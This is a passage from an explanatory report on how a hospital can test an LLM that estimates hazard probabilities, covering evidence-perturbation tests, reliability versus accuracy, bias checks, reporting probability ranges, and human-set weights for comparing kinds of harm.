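In the prompt for the outage, 2 of 25 similar hospitals had one last year. The hospital changes this figure to 6 of 25 in one version and to none in another, and leaves everything else alone. The probability should rise in the first version and fall in the second. Each version should use the same four phrasings, so that the effects of wording mostly cancel out.

*Hearsay or Fact?* used this kind of test on everyday scenes, adding one sentence that made a statement more likely or less likely. In all 15 combinations of model and setup, the probabilities moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points. In 13 of them, the shift was smaller when the prompt introduced the sentence with "Someone said that" than when it presented the sentence as something learned. The hospital should therefore present the evidence the same way in every version.

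The expected direction isn't always obvious. In that study, the researcher judged 20 of the added sentences without seeing their labels, and 3 of the judgments differed from the labels. A second person at the hospital should write down the expected direction before anyone sees the model's answers. The right size of the change is harder to specify, so this step mainly tests direction.

Removing all the evidence could raise or lower a single hazard's score, because the model may fall back on a general figure. Across many past cases, however, the scores should become less accurate, as Lorenz and Fritz's benchmark estimates did.

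Scores can pass step 1 and still fail steps 3 and 4. Suppose another model scores hazards by their titles alone. It gives 30% to the 20 hazards with alarming titles, such as "ransomware attack", and 5% to the other 80. New wordings and reruns add a variance of only 0.03, compared with 0.70 between hazards, so its reliability is 0.70 / 0.73 = 0.96. But 10% of the hazards in each group happened (2 of 20 and 8 of 80), so the titles did not help predict which ones would.

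| Test | Model that uses the evidence | Model that uses the title |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of one query | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Brier score on past cases (base rate: 0.090) | 0.081 | 0.100 |
| Outage estimate, 2 of 25 similar hospitals affected | 8% | 5% |
| Outage estimate, 6 of 25 affected | 19% | 5% |
| Outage estimate, none of 25 affected | 4% | 5% |

A hospital that checked only reliability would choose the wrong model. (With just ten events, the Brier score of 0.100 doesn't prove that the title-based model is worse than the base rate, but it gives no sign of skill either.)

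Real models can be consistent without being accurate. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 2,377 student essays. One or two calls were enough for a self-consistency of at least 0.80, but on most of the essay sets, averaging more calls didn't make the grades as accurate as a second trained human's. On one exam, the models' average grades differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale.

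Comparing scores with human ratings can also miss a bias. Kishore simulated ratings of short texts with a built-in preference for longer ones. The averaged ratings had a reliability of 0.93 and a correlation of 0.88 with human ratings, and only a test designed to detect length bias revealed the preference. The hospital can test for this bias by adding a paragraph of irrelevant history to a hazard description, which should not change the probability.

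### Which tests to run first

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, check whether a model's ratings are consistent before comparing them with human ratings. It makes sense for the hospital to check consistency first too, because this requires no outcome data. If single answers vary widely, the result of step 3 depends partly on which answer the hospital kept.

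But a poor result in step 1 shouldn't end the test. The evidence-based model in the table has a reliability of only 0.56, and averaging can raise that, though it can't help the title-based model, which makes the same mistakes every time. The hospital should choose the number of phrasings and runs in steps 1 and 2, and use the averaged scores from then on.

If past cases are scarce, the hospital can do step 4 before step 3. Step 4 takes only a few dozen queries per hazard, and a model whose scores don't reflect the incident log isn't worth years of record keeping. A model that passes step 4 may still be badly calibrated, so the hospital should start recording outcomes anyway.

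The tests apply only to the model version the hospital used. In Sunkavalli's study, all five version changes shifted the average grades, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five shifts. The hospital could likewise keep a fixed set of 20 hazard descriptions and rescore them after every update.

### Step 5: report ranges instead of a colour

After these tests, the hospital has to decide what to show the manager. The manager can learn from an amber cell only that the likelihood of the outage is between 1% and 10%, and step 2 showed that the cell could easily have been red.

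For a hazard centred on 8%, the averages over the four phrasings mostly fall between 4% and 15%. This range reflects only changes in wording and reruns, so the hospital should also look at the past cases. Of the 80 cases with a forecast of 7.5%, 4 happened, which is consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 12%. A cautious report would combine the two ranges and give 2% to 15%. Asking the model for a range would be less safe, since the ranges in Lorenz and Fritz's study often missed the true value.

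Suppose the finance department estimates that such an outage would cost between £50,000 and £600,000. The expected loss is then between £1,000 (2% × £50,000) and £90,000 (15% × £600,000) a year. Both extremes are unlikely, because each requires the probability and the cost to be at the same end of their ranges.

Even a ninetyfold range supports conclusions about what to buy that the amber cell does not. If a £500 yearly alarm service would prevent the outage, it is worth buying anywhere in the range. A second data centre at £150,000 a year isn't worth buying for this hazard alone. A £20,000 backup connection may or may not be worth buying, so the hospital should find out more before deciding. If it learned that an outage costs at most £100,000, the expected loss would be at most £15,000 and the connection would be too expensive.

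Ranges take up more space than colours, and a manager with 40 rows may still want to sort the rows. The hospital can sort them by the middle of each range and mark those whose range includes a decision threshold. Riley and colleagues recommend that clinical experts and patient groups help set such thresholds for medical decisions by weighing the benefits and harms of acting.

### What severity needs as well

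Once the hospital has defined the event and the period, anyone can later check whether the outage happened. Severity also needs a unit of harm. A "4" could refer to money, cancelled appointments or injured patients, and a model might use a different unit in each row. Even money can be ambiguous, as the ransom question in Lorenz and Fritz's study showed.

If severity has a stated unit, the hospital can test much of that column in the same way. It can ask the model how many appointments an outage would cancel, reword the question, change the length of the outage, and compare the answers with past incidents.

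This kind of test can't show how to compare different kinds of harm. Suppose one hazard would cancel 2,000 appointments and another, equally likely, would permanently injure one patient. The cancellations are worse if the hospital treats one such injury as equivalent to 1,000 cancelled appointments, but the injury is worse if the hospital treats it as equivalent to 5,000. A model may rank the two hazards the same way in all 20 runs, but incident records can't show that the weight behind the ranking is right, because it is a value judgement. Clinicians and patients should choose the weight, and the hospital should print it above the matrix and ask the model to estimate only the numbers of cancelled appointments and injuries.
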